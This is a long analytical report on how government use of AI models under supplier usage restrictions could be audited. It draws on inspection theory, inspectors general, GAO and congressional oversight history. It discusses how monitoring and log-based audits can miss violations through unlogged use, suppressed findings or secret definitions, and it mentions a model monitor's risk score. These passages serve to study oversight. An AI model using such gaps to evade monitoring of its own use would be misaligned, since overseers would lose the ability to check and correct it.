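A checker responsible for several agencies also has to divide up its staff. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study prompted by the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, finds that a checker should spread its effort across everyone it inspects if each extra hour of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before. If each extra hour adds more, the checker should pick one at random and concentrate on it. Random sampling of logs has diminishing returns. Learning how an unfamiliar classified program works probably has increasing returns, because an inspector may understand very little for the first few weeks. In that case, thoroughly examining one randomly chosen agency could be better than briefly visiting each.

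### How far a clean report should change a belief

If 80 of 100 agencies comply with a restriction and 20 break it, a checker who catches 40% of violators will catch 8. The other 12 get clean reports, as do the 80 that comply, so 80 of the 92 clean reports are accurate. An outsider who was 80% confident that a particular agency complied should therefore be 87% confident after seeing a clean report. If the checker catches 90% of violators, only 2 violators get clean reports, and the outsider's confidence should rise to 98%.

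This is an application of Bayes's rule. If p is the outsider's belief beforehand and q is the checker's chance of catching a violator, the belief after a clean report is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The formula assumes that agencies that comply always get clean reports, which would not hold for a classifier that raises false alarms.

| Chance of catching a violator | Belief after a clean report, starting from 80% | Starting from 30% |
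|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% |
| 22% (10,000 sessions, half the violations unlogged) | 84% | 36% |
| 40% (10,000 sessions, complete log) | 87% | 42% |
| 90% | 98% | 81% |

A clean report from a weak inspection changes people's views only slightly. If a supporter of the agency is 80% confident that it is complying and a critic is 30% confident, a clean report from the checker who reads 10,000 sessions narrows the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 45. A clean report from the checker with a 90% chance of catching a violation narrows it to 17.

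The 0% row describes an assurance from the agency that nobody can test. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, write that a legislator can get information by monitoring an agency directly or by asking either the agency or a knowledgeable third party. They argue that the listener can be certain of a statement only if the speaker is known to have no motive to lie. An agency that breaks a restriction has a motive to deny it. It would give the same assurance as an agency that complies, so the assurance alone should not change anyone's mind about whether the agency complied.

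Repeated inspections help when each has a new chance of finding a violation. If the agency commits 50 violations every month and the inspector draws a new sample of 10,000 each time, the chance of missing every violation for six months is about 5%. Six clean reports would raise the outsider's belief that the agency is complying from 80% to nearly 99%. But if the violations occur on a system that keeps no log, the sixth report is as uninformative as the first. Someone reading a long series of clean reports should therefore ask whether the inspectors ever changed where they looked.

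### When the risk of detection deters

Inspection can also prevent violations. Let g be what an agency gains from a violation that nobody detects, c the penalty if the checker detects it, and q the chance of detection. If complying brings neither gain nor loss, the agency can expect (1 − q)g − qc from a violation. It does better to comply when that amount is below zero, which means that

q > g / (g + c).

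Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state under an arms control treaty. If the penalty is a quarter of the gain, the chance of detection must exceed 80% to deter a violation. In the million-session example, the inspector would need to read about 32,000 sessions to reach that level. Reading 10,000 sessions gives a 40% chance of detection, which would deter the agency only if the penalty were more than one and a half times the gain.

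Public transport works with far fewer inspections because the fine is many times the fare. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough to remove the average gain from fare-dodging. Avenhaus applied this model to Munich, where the actual figures were close to the optimum, but inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggested this was partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. An agency has even better warning of an inspection because it issues the inspector's pass.

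Penalties for government agencies are hard to measure and often small compared with what officials believe is at stake. An official who thinks an unlawful search might stop a bombing will set g very high. The agency may also keep what it gained, because analysts can't easily forget whom a suspect has been meeting, whereas a state caught with forbidden missiles can be made to destroy them. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) allows for a violator who keeps some of the gain even after a challenge. If the agency keeps all of it, the condition becomes q > g/c, and a penalty smaller than the gain can't deter the agency even if detection is certain.

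An agency might also respond to inspection by violating less often. Reading 58,000 sessions gives a 95% chance of catching an agency with 50 violations, but only about a 6% chance of catching one with a single violation. Random inspection is therefore better at deterring a large surveillance programme than at deterring an occasional search for a politically valuable target.

Weissenberger divides treaty partners into those who comply anyway, those who violate whatever the risk, and those whom good verification can deter. Suppose an outsider thinks a particular agency has an 80% chance of being the first type, 5% the second and 15% the third, and that only a detection rate above 80% would deter the third type. If the agency and the outsider both know that a 90% checker is at work, the outsider can be 95% confident of compliance before reading any report. A clean report then raises this to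 more than 99%. The 40% checker wouldn't deter the third type, so a clean report would raise the outsider's confidence only from 80% to 87%. Weissenberger also finds that verification may not be worth having in some cases, such as when the other side is very likely to comply anyway.

### What the formulas leave out

All of these calculations treat q as a property of the inspection, which assumes that a checker who finds a violation will recognise it and report it. A checker who depends on the agency may not do so. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested the effect of such dependence. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit,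 when the true figures were typically higher. After the researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment concerned smoke and waste water, but it is good evidence that an auditor with full access can still produce worthless clean reports. The researchers discovered this because they had figures for the true emissions. On a classified network, a second cleared reviewer would need to repeat part of the first one's work.

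Even an independent checker may have to apply the agency's secret definition of a violation. If that definition permits a use, q is zero for that use, and an outsider who considers it a violation should stay at 80%. Sampling more sessions would not help, but the checker could publish the definition or separately count the sessions that would be violations on an ordinary reading of the restriction.

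The agency may also be able to block a finding. If a checker catches violators 90% of the time but the agency replaces half of the bad reports with clean summaries, the effective detection rate is 45%. A clean report then raises an outsider's confidence that the agency is complying to 88% instead of 98%. Suppression also weakens deterrence when the penalty is mainly public embarrassment, because the public never hears of the violation. Requiring the checker to publish a result every quarter offers some protection, since readers will suspect that a missing report was bad, unless the agency also delays clean reports often enough to make delays look normal.

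### Routine inspection and waiting for complaints

Inspectors can target their search if someone tells them where to look. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called routine inspection "police patrol" oversight and compared it with "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, legislators or their staff read documents, commission studies and hold hearings whether or not they suspect anything. In fire alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, then responds when they complain.

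McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer fire alarms. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik summarises their argument that complaints direct Congress to the problems its voters care about, and that interest groups bear most of the cost of monitoring. Congress may therefore control an agency well even if it holds few inspections.

The argument depends on people noticing when an agency harms them. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, note that few outsiders can alert Congress to problems in secret intelligence work. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that "intelligence is a black box". He contrasted it with the problems at Walter Reed, a military hospital, which Washington Post journalists exposed. Organised groups are scarce as well. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence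 Oversight*, found that only 1,101 of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory were concerned with foreign policy, and that intelligence attracts even weaker support.

The two restrictions at the centre of the 2026 dispute differ in how likely outsiders are to notice a violation. A person whose messages a model has sorted and summarised will probably never find out. A missile strike has survivors and leaves wreckage, so people outside the agency may well complain, but they can't tell from the damage whether an officer approved the target. In either case, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. If a violating agency had a 5% chance of provoking a complaint in a year, a year without complaints would raise an observer's confidence that the agency was complying from 80% to only 81%.

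The people best placed to raise an alarm work for the agency, its contractors or the model's supplier, and some have reasons to keep quiet or exaggerate. A supplier may not want to lose a customer, while a competitor may be too ready to call its rival's safeguards worthless. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) examines the same problem in elections, where activists and rival candidates warn voters about incumbents. It concludes that a rival's warnings can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort or expense.

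The public can't verify a warning about a classified network, so someone with a clearance has to. Complaints and inspections therefore work better together than either does alone. If an employee reports that one unit is misusing the model, and that unit accounts for 5,000 of the month's million sessions, an inspector can read all 5,000 in less time than the original random sample would take.

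## Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

When an employee reports that a unit is misusing a model on a classified network, the agency's inspector general is usually the official best placed to find out whether the report is true. Inspectors general have their own auditors, investigators and lawyers, many of whom have security clearances, and they can open an inquiry without a complaint. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examines the same agencies from outside. Both have found serious problems in secret work that other overseers had approved or never seen, though often years after the problems began.

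### The Inspector General Act

Congress created the office of inspector general in the Inspector General Act of 1978, starting with twelve agencies. In the large departments, the president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice. Under the law, the president should choose based on integrity and professional ability, without regard to party.

An inspector general reports to both the agency head and Congress. The agency head has general supervision but normally can't stop an audit or investigation. The inspector general writes a report every six months, and the agency head must send it to Congress within 30 days. The agency head may add comments but can't change the report. Reports of serious or flagrant problems must be sent to Congress within seven days. The inspector general has a right to the agency's records and can subpoena documents from private companies. In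 an AI case, those companies could include the integrator that built the analysts' software and the cloud company that holds records of which accounts called the model.

Congress added the main national security departments later, and gave their heads a power that most agency heads lack.

| Inspector general | Post created by statute | Who can stop an inquiry | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|---|
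| Department of Defense | 1982 | The secretary, in matters such as operational plans and intelligence | The inspector general reports the decision within 30 days, and the secretary then explains it |
| Department of Justice | 1988 | The attorney general, in matters such as intelligence and undercover operations | The inspector general forwards the attorney general's written reasons within 30 days |
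| CIA | 1989 | The director, to protect vital national security interests | The director sends reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days |
| Intelligence community | 2010 | The director of national intelligence, on the same ground | As for the CIA |

Agency heads have rarely used this power in public. In one known case, Attorney General Janet Reno held back a report by the Justice Department's inspector general on alleged links between the CIA and cocaine traffickers. The inspector general finished the report in December 1997 and published it in July 1998. The requirement to notify Congress probably discourages agency heads from using the power. However, an agency can also hinder an inspector general by withholding records or a security clearance, and it doesn't necessarily have to notify Congress when it does so.

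### The dispute over access to records

Inspectors general's right to an agency's records is less clear in practice than the 1978 law suggests. From 2010, the FBI withheld some records, including grand jury material and wiretapped conversations, from the Justice Department's inspector general until officials had approved their release. As the department's inspector general, Horowitz (2014) described the problem to a House committee in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* and noted that 47 inspectors general had jointly complained about similar obstacles.

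The department's lawyers mostly sided with the FBI. Office of Legal Counsel (2015), an opinion from the Justice Department office that interprets the law for the executive branch, accepted that the inspector general could see protected records for some investigations. The restrictions still applied to inquiries "only tangentially related" to criminal law enforcement or counterintelligence, such as routine financial audits. According to The Intercept (2015), Horowitz's office objected that the department would now decide what its own inspector could see.

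Congress strengthened the right of access in December 2016 but kept what a later Office of Legal Counsel note calls a special procedure for grand jury material. The dispute is relevant to AI because analysts may feed a model the same kinds of records the FBI withheld. Under the 2015 opinion, an agency might have treated an audit of its language model as a routine technology review and removed wiretapped messages from the logs before the auditors arrived.

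### The President's Surveillance Program

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept certain international communications of people in the United States without a court order. The programme also collected records of who contacted whom by telephone and internet. It ran under presidential authority until early 2007, with renewals roughly every 45 days.

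The leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees were briefed on the Stellar Wind programme on 25 October 2001, and the presiding judge of the FISA court learned of it in January 2002. The NSA's inspector general was not briefed until August 2002, ten months after the programme began. A later review by the inspector general's office could not establish exactly why. Emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports* quotes a passage reporting that the NSA's general counsel said the president would not allow the briefing. One suggested explanation was that Bush wanted to wait for a permanent inspector general instead of an acting one, but this would not account for the last four months, because Joel Brenner had taken the post in April.

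The dates for the other inspectors general are less precise. In January 2006, after the press had exposed the programme, the Defense Department's inspector general received a letter from 39 members of Congress asking for a review and faxed it to the NSA's inspector general. The Justice Department's inspector general announced an inquiry in November 2006. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) did not exist until 2005, and its oversight staff did not get timely access. These delays did not require the formal power to stop an inquiry, because the White House controlled who could know about the programme.

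Once the White House had cleared him, the NSA's inspector general found problems that had not come up in earlier briefings. According to the declassified annex by NSA OIG, the office issued twelve reports on the programme and related activities between February 2003 and June 2008. One covered what it believed were the first two violations of the president's authorisation. Both were unintentional, and happened partly because few, if any, of the operational staff were allowed to read the authorisation. The inspector general thought it unreasonable to punish people for breaking an order they had never seen, and recommended giving them written instructions. General Michael Hayden, the agency's director, issued the first instructions in March 2003, seventeen months into the programme. Another inquiry led to the replacement of the programme manager.

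These results are useful, and they came from an inspector general whom the NSA's director had appointed. The director filled that post until Congress made it a presidential appointment in 2014. But the reports were slow to reach Congress. The Senate intelligence committee received the report on the two violations on 31 May 2006, and the House committee received it on 2 January 2008. The White House had parts of another report removed before the committees saw it.

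The office tested a sample of files on surveillance targets to see whether each decision had adequate support under the programme's own standards, and found no evidence of intentional misuse. But it could not judge whether those standards were lawful, which depended on classified Justice Department opinions. On 8 December 2003 the inspector general asked the vice president's counsel for the opinions and was told that Hayden would have to make the request. The next day he sent Hayden a memorandum asking him to do so.

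In 2008, Congress ordered a fuller review by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They interviewed about 200 people, read thousands of documents and published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* in 2009.

The joint review found that for the first year and a half only one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, knew about the programme. Yoo wrote the opinions supporting it without the knowledge of his supervisor, Jay Bybee. His main opinion left out a section of the surveillance statute that allows 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war, although that section suggested Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also described some of the activities inaccurately. The five inspectors general reported that secrecy had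 kept the Justice Department from properly reviewing the programme's legality in its earliest phase.

Yoo's successors, not an inspector general, had discovered these flaws in 2003 and 2004. The joint review explained to Congress and the public what had gone wrong, nearly eight years after the programme started, but it had gaps. Yoo, former Attorney General John Ashcroft and three other senior officials declined to be interviewed or did not reply, and the reviewers could not compel them. The White House did not answer the NSA office's request for records of its meetings. That office relied on the programme managers' counts of the phone numbers and addresses under surveillance, and did not check those counts.

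Much of the detail stayed secret until April 2015, when, after a lawsuit by The New York Times, the government released a redacted version of the longer classified report by the Inspectors General of DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009). The release included the Justice Department's volume, DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement* (2009), which is more than 400 pages long and records violations of the court orders that later replaced the president's authority.

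### National security letters

The Justice Department inspector general's 2007 review of national security letters is closer to what an audit of AI use might look like, because the reviewers counted individual uses of a power. A national security letter is a written demand for telephone, internet, bank or credit records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act of 2001 made the letters much easier to issue, and the FBI recorded about 143,000 requests from 2003 to 2005.

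Congress ordered the review in 2006, and the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, published it in March 2007. His staff visited four FBI field offices and read 77 case files containing 293 national security letters. They found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported, in 17 of the files. The FBI's own reporting system had identified 26 possible violations across the whole bureau from 2003 through 2005. The four offices weren't a random sample, so the figures can't be scaled up to a national total, but Fine saw no reason to think that those offices were unusually careless.

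The review also checked the FBI's count and found about 17% more letters in the files than the central database listed for those files. The department used that database to prepare its reports to Congress, so the committees had been receiving figures that were too low. A sample drawn from the database would have missed the unlisted letters.

Some demands bypassed the official procedure. An FBI headquarters unit sent more than 700 "exigent letters" to three telephone companies, claiming an emergency and usually promising that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency and nobody had requested a subpoena. Even a perfect database of national security letters would have omitted these demands, because exigent letters were not national security letters. The practice began in 2003, four years before the public heard of it, and some FBI lawyers had known about it since 2004.

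An audit of the logs would likewise miss unlogged use of a language model. Fine's staff found the exigent letters because they looked at how the FBI obtained telephone records in practice, not only at the files it kept for that purpose.

### The Carter Page applications

Between October 2016 and June 2017 the FBI asked the FISA court four times for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Justice Department lawyers reviewed each application and judges approved all four. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. For example, the FBI had failed to tell the court that Page had previously given another US agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email on that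 point.

Horowitz's staff spent about 20 months reading more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 witnesses. They found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to open the investigation, but they were not satisfied with the explanations for the errors. The department's lawyers and the judges had missed the problems largely because they worked from what the FBI chose to put in the application, while the inspector general could compare the application with the FBI's own files.

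Horowitz then examined other applications, because one from a politically charged investigation was weak evidence about the rest. FBI agents are supposed to keep a "Woods file" of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. His staff selected 29 applications about Americans from eight field offices. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI could not find the file for four of them. The other 25 applications all had apparent errors or unsupported facts, averaging about 20 each.

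These numbers made the applications look worse than they probably were. The department reviewed all 29 and told the court it had found 209 errors, four of which it considered material. The department was judging its own errors, but many were minor, such as a wrong date. In a final report in 2021, Horowitz counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure in the 29 cases. He also reported that at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications lacked all or part of the required file.

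Auditors of a language model would also have to distinguish poor records from forbidden use. An analyst who forgets to enter a case number breaks a rule, but someone reading a total of "400 violations" would assume something much more serious.

### The removals of January 2025

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to each case. Trump gave neither. Robert Storch of the Defense Department was among those dismissed. Two months earlier he had released DoD OIG's evaluation (2024) of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's services and governance, which found that the office had fallen behind on some of its work. No evidence links the evaluation to his removal.

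Storch and seven others sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could send Congress the notice and remove them again after 30 days. Under this ruling, the statute can delay a removal and force a president to explain it, but it can't keep an inspector general in office.

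Trump nominated Platte Moring, a lawyer, to replace Storch. The Senate confirmed Christopher Fox, his nominee for inspector general of the intelligence community, in October 2025. Presidents have always appointed these officials, and a nominee may turn out to be independent. But by custom, inspectors general had usually stayed on when a new president took office. An inspector general examining whether the Department of War broke a restriction now knows that the president can dismiss them with few legal consequences. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors gives some reason to think such dependence affects what inspectors report, although the pressure there came through payment rather than the threat of dismissal.

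The record since then is mixed. In December 2025, under an acting head, the Defense Department's office published a report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. It found that he had sent details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone, contrary to department policy and at some risk to the operation. The office thus kept enough independence to publish findings against a sitting secretary. But its investigators had trouble getting evidence. Hegseth declined an interview, and because the app had deleted some of the messages, they relied on the version a journalist had already published in The Atlantic. Investigators looking into activity on a classified network would normally have no published copy to use.

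### GAO's access to secret programmes

GAO belongs to the legislative branch. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. This makes GAO harder for a president to influence than an inspector general. But GAO has weaker access to intelligence work. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

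GAO has obtained some classified material on military AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), its staff reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Department of Defense and picked four for closer study. Such a list gives auditors a starting point they would not otherwise have, because the department, unlike most agencies, does not have to keep and publish an inventory of its AI uses. Several years earlier, GAO found that the department's first attempt at an inventory left out classified activities.

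GAO can still have difficulty obtaining more sensitive information. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (August 2025) examined how the department responds to GAO and recommended that the department and GAO agree on procedures for requests involving highly sensitive information. Management accepted the recommendation, but the inspector general would not close it without confirming a change. Without agreed procedures, a GAO team asking for prompts from a Top Secret network could spend months negotiating over who may read them and where.

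### The October 2026 survey

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the most detailed recent outside review of how the department supervises its AI projects. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for this approach, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included systems for recognising targets and processing surveillance. Officials from four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Responsible AI tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor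 the system after deployment, and the other seven said someone would. Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations.

The answers about monitoring matter most for usage restrictions. If nobody records what a system does after deployment, an inspector may later have no records to review. A "don't know" is weaker evidence than a "no", especially since some of the projects were at an early stage, but it suggests that those teams had no firm plan for monitoring.

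Central supervision was limited. The department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI division in 2023 but had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had problems the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

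In August 2025 the department also moved its AI office, which includes the Responsible AI division, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The January 2026 AI strategy then defined Responsible AI as using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The office that might have helped enforce a supplier's restrictions therefore works under a policy against them.

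GAO's findings can't show whether anyone broke a usage restriction. The survey covered 10 of the 378 projects the department had reported by February 2026, and officials believed the true total was higher. GAO did not choose the ten at random and warned that the results don't apply to the department as a whole. Its staff asked officials about their projects and did not sample prompts or outputs. The six tenets cover oversight, testing and monitoring but do not forbid particular uses, so a project could satisfy all of them and still profile Americans. They are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo and not a "department instruction".

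The survey is also limited by its timing, because the answers predate Hegseth's "any lawful use" order and the dispute with Anthropic. GAO ran the survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported, and updated its descriptions of the projects to March 2026.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. GAO can't force an agency to act, and according to Legis1, the department had 1,567 open GAO recommendations in July 2026. Of the 79 GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier, the department had carried out 17, and GAO had taken another 16 off the priority list.

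### Auditing a usage restriction

No inspector general appears to have published an audit of whether an agency followed a usage restriction on a language model in a classified deployment, though a classified audit may exist. Inspectors general have the legal authority to conduct such audits, and their earlier reviews suggest what one would require.

Auditors would need a written rule to test against, which government auditing standards call the criterion. It can come from a law, a policy or a contract, so an inspector general could audit the department against the surveillance clause in OpenAI's agreement even though OpenAI has no right to inspect. The clause would first have to be turned into questions that two auditors would answer the same way. For example, did the session use data about people in the United States? Did the analyst ask about a named person or try to pick individuals out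 of a group? Which investigation or legal authority justified it? If the agency relies on a secret legal opinion to decide what counts as surveillance, the auditors need that opinion before they start. Sixteen months after receiving his clearance, the NSA's inspector general was still asking for such an opinion.

Auditors would also need the original logs and a way to tell whether they are complete. Fine's staff discovered the FBI's missing letters by comparing the database with the case files. For a model in a classified cloud, auditors could compare the agency's logs with the cloud company's records of how many times each account called the model. If the company recorded 1.2 million calls in a month and the agency's log contained 1 million, the auditors would know to look for the other 200,000 before drawing any sample. An air-gapped installation may have no such outside record, so auditors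 would have to copy activity records directly from the machines.

A record like a Woods file could help auditors learn why an analyst asked a question. The agency could require analysts to enter a case number and a short reason before querying data about Americans, and auditors could check a sample of those entries against the case files. Horowitz's results suggest that many entries would be sloppy. Even so, auditors could ask the analyst about a specific false or missing reason.

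Inspectors general have plenty of accountants and lawyers, but this work also requires engineers with the right clearances. The engineers would have to search millions of records, recognise automated queries, and work out whether a risk score such as the one Claude Gov's monitor produces means anything. The department has had trouble supplying such expertise even for itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and that the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. An inspector general could borrow engineers from the company that made the model, but the company would have its own stake in the result.

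Speed would be another difficulty. GAO's review ran from September 2024 to October 2026, during which suppliers replaced their models several times. An audit of a single clause on a single network could be much quicker, particularly if the agency kept searchable logs and the auditors returned every few months instead of starting over.

An inspector general can begin an audit of compliance with AI usage restrictions on their own initiative, but the head of a national security department may be able to stop it, and the president can remove the inspector general. The 2007 review of national security letters and the 2009 review of the surveillance programme both went ahead because Congress had ordered them by statute and specified the questions.

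## The intelligence and armed services committees of Congress

Congress can investigate directly as well as order others to investigate. Most of this direct work falls to the intelligence committee and the armed services committee in each chamber. As elected officials, their members may see classified material without the background investigation that everyone else needs. They write the bills that authorise the agencies' spending, and no agency head or president can dismiss them. In theory, they are better placed than an inspector general to check whether a usage restriction is being followed, but they have often learned of problems late, and some members who learned of one couldn't tell anybody.

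### The Church Committee

Until the 1970s, a few senior members of Congress supervised the intelligence agencies informally, and some preferred not to know much. In 1956, Senator Leverett Saltonstall told the Senate there was information about the CIA that he "would rather not have." In January 1975, weeks after The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church of Idaho.

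The Church Committee published its main findings in 1975 and 1976. For 30 years three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams. Church disclosed this programme at a public hearing over the Ford administration's objections. The committee also found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters and that the FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King. It blamed Congress, too, for passing vague laws and then failing to check how the agencies used them.

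The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The older armed services committees oversee the military more broadly. Several intelligence agencies, including the NSA, belong to the Department of Defense, so the same language model could come under different committees depending on who uses it and why.

### The duty to inform and its exceptions

Since 1980 the law has required the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The president must also ensure that the committees promptly learn of any illegal intelligence activity. That requirement would cover an unlawful use of a language model, but an agency can break a company's contractual restriction without breaking the law. The committees might then learn of the breach only if they asked.

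The law allows much narrower briefings on covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. In extraordinary circumstances the president can inform only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The definition of covert action excludes work done mainly to gather intelligence, so a model that sorts intercepted messages shouldn't qualify. But the White House limited briefings on the President's Surveillance Program to a similarly small group, and a Congressional Research Service memorandum of January 2006 concluded that this limit appeared inconsistent with the law. For the Defense Department's most sensitive special access programmes, the secretary can similarly waive the usual report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee.

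Members depend on cleared staff to read documents, notice gaps and prepare questions. Each intelligence committee has only a few dozen staff, who must cover satellites, spies and cyber operations as well as AI. Members have usually had no staff with them in the most restricted briefings.

### Budgets and subpoenas

Control of money is the committees' strongest power. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of commercial and government records. A classified annex to the spending bill let work on some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, although the public saw the cutoff as the end of the project. Journalists later reported that parts had moved to the NSA. No one could tell from the public law alone which tools had survived.

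Committees can also subpoena documents, but enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch is slow. The statute that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena excludes executive branch officials acting in their official capacity. The executive branch may also try to block a subpoena to a company. In 1976 a House subcommittee demanded AT&T's records of the warrantless wiretaps that the FBI had requested. AT&T was prepared to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington avoided ruling for either side and pressed them to negotiate over access to a sample. A committee that subpoenaed a cloud company's records of calls to a language model could end up in a similar dispute.

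### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a White House briefing on the President's Surveillance Program on 17 July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. He said the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness. He felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or a lawyer. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms and released it in December 2005, after the press had exposed the programme.

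Oversight failed mainly because Rockefeller, who knew the programme existed, had neither the documents nor the expert help he needed to judge it. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, thought Rockefeller had lacked will. He said senators had real tools for influencing the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts was partly right, since Rockefeller could have demanded a fuller briefing or tried to hold up a bill, but he could not have told most of his colleagues why.

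A briefing on AI could easily go the same way. Suppose officials tell a senator that a model "helps analysts organise lawfully acquired data". She would need an engineer to ask whether automated programs also call the model, and a lawyer to ask whether "lawfully acquired" includes location records bought from a broker. Without them, she might leave believing someone had checked the restriction.

### Senator Wyden's question

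At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden already knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. His office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and gave him a chance to correct his answer after the hearing, but he did not correct it. The public learned about the bulk collection in June from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Clapper then called his answer "clearly erroneous" in a letter to the committee.

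Wyden had the access, expertise and will, but he did not report what he knew because he believed that secrecy rules prevented him from contradicting a false statement made in front of him. Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could in public, and later that he had been thinking of a different programme. In either case, anyone relying on the hearing would have believed something false, although several people in the room knew the truth.

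Most of Wyden's colleagues on the committee supported the phone-records programme, so their silence did not mean they were unaware of it. A committee may likewise know exactly how an agency uses a model, approve of the use, and say nothing that would help the public decide whether it is "mass surveillance".

### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The programme had begun in 2002, but until September 2006 the CIA had briefed only the committee's two leaders on it. The CIA offered more than six million pages of records for the study, but required committee staff to read them in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it provided that had a section reserved for the committee.

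In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had been able to read were disappearing. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said the CIA had removed more than 900. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's section to find out how its staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The agency's director, John Brennan, publicly denied that the CIA had hacked into the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised to Feinstein. A review board he appointed recommended no punishment.

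Even so, the committee finished its study, which ran to more than 6,700 pages and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate information. The full study is still secret, but in December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, after months of argument over what the CIA could black out. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed many of the conclusions and pointed out that the staff had not interviewed CIA officers.

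For the first four years the committee's problem was access. After 2009 it had access, expertise and, at least among the Democrats, plenty of will, but the CIA controlled the network its staff used. Committee staff examining AI logs would be wise to keep their own copy in the Senate's secure rooms. If the agency refused to allow this, they could keep a numbered list of the records and compare it with the originals later.

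### The case for secret review

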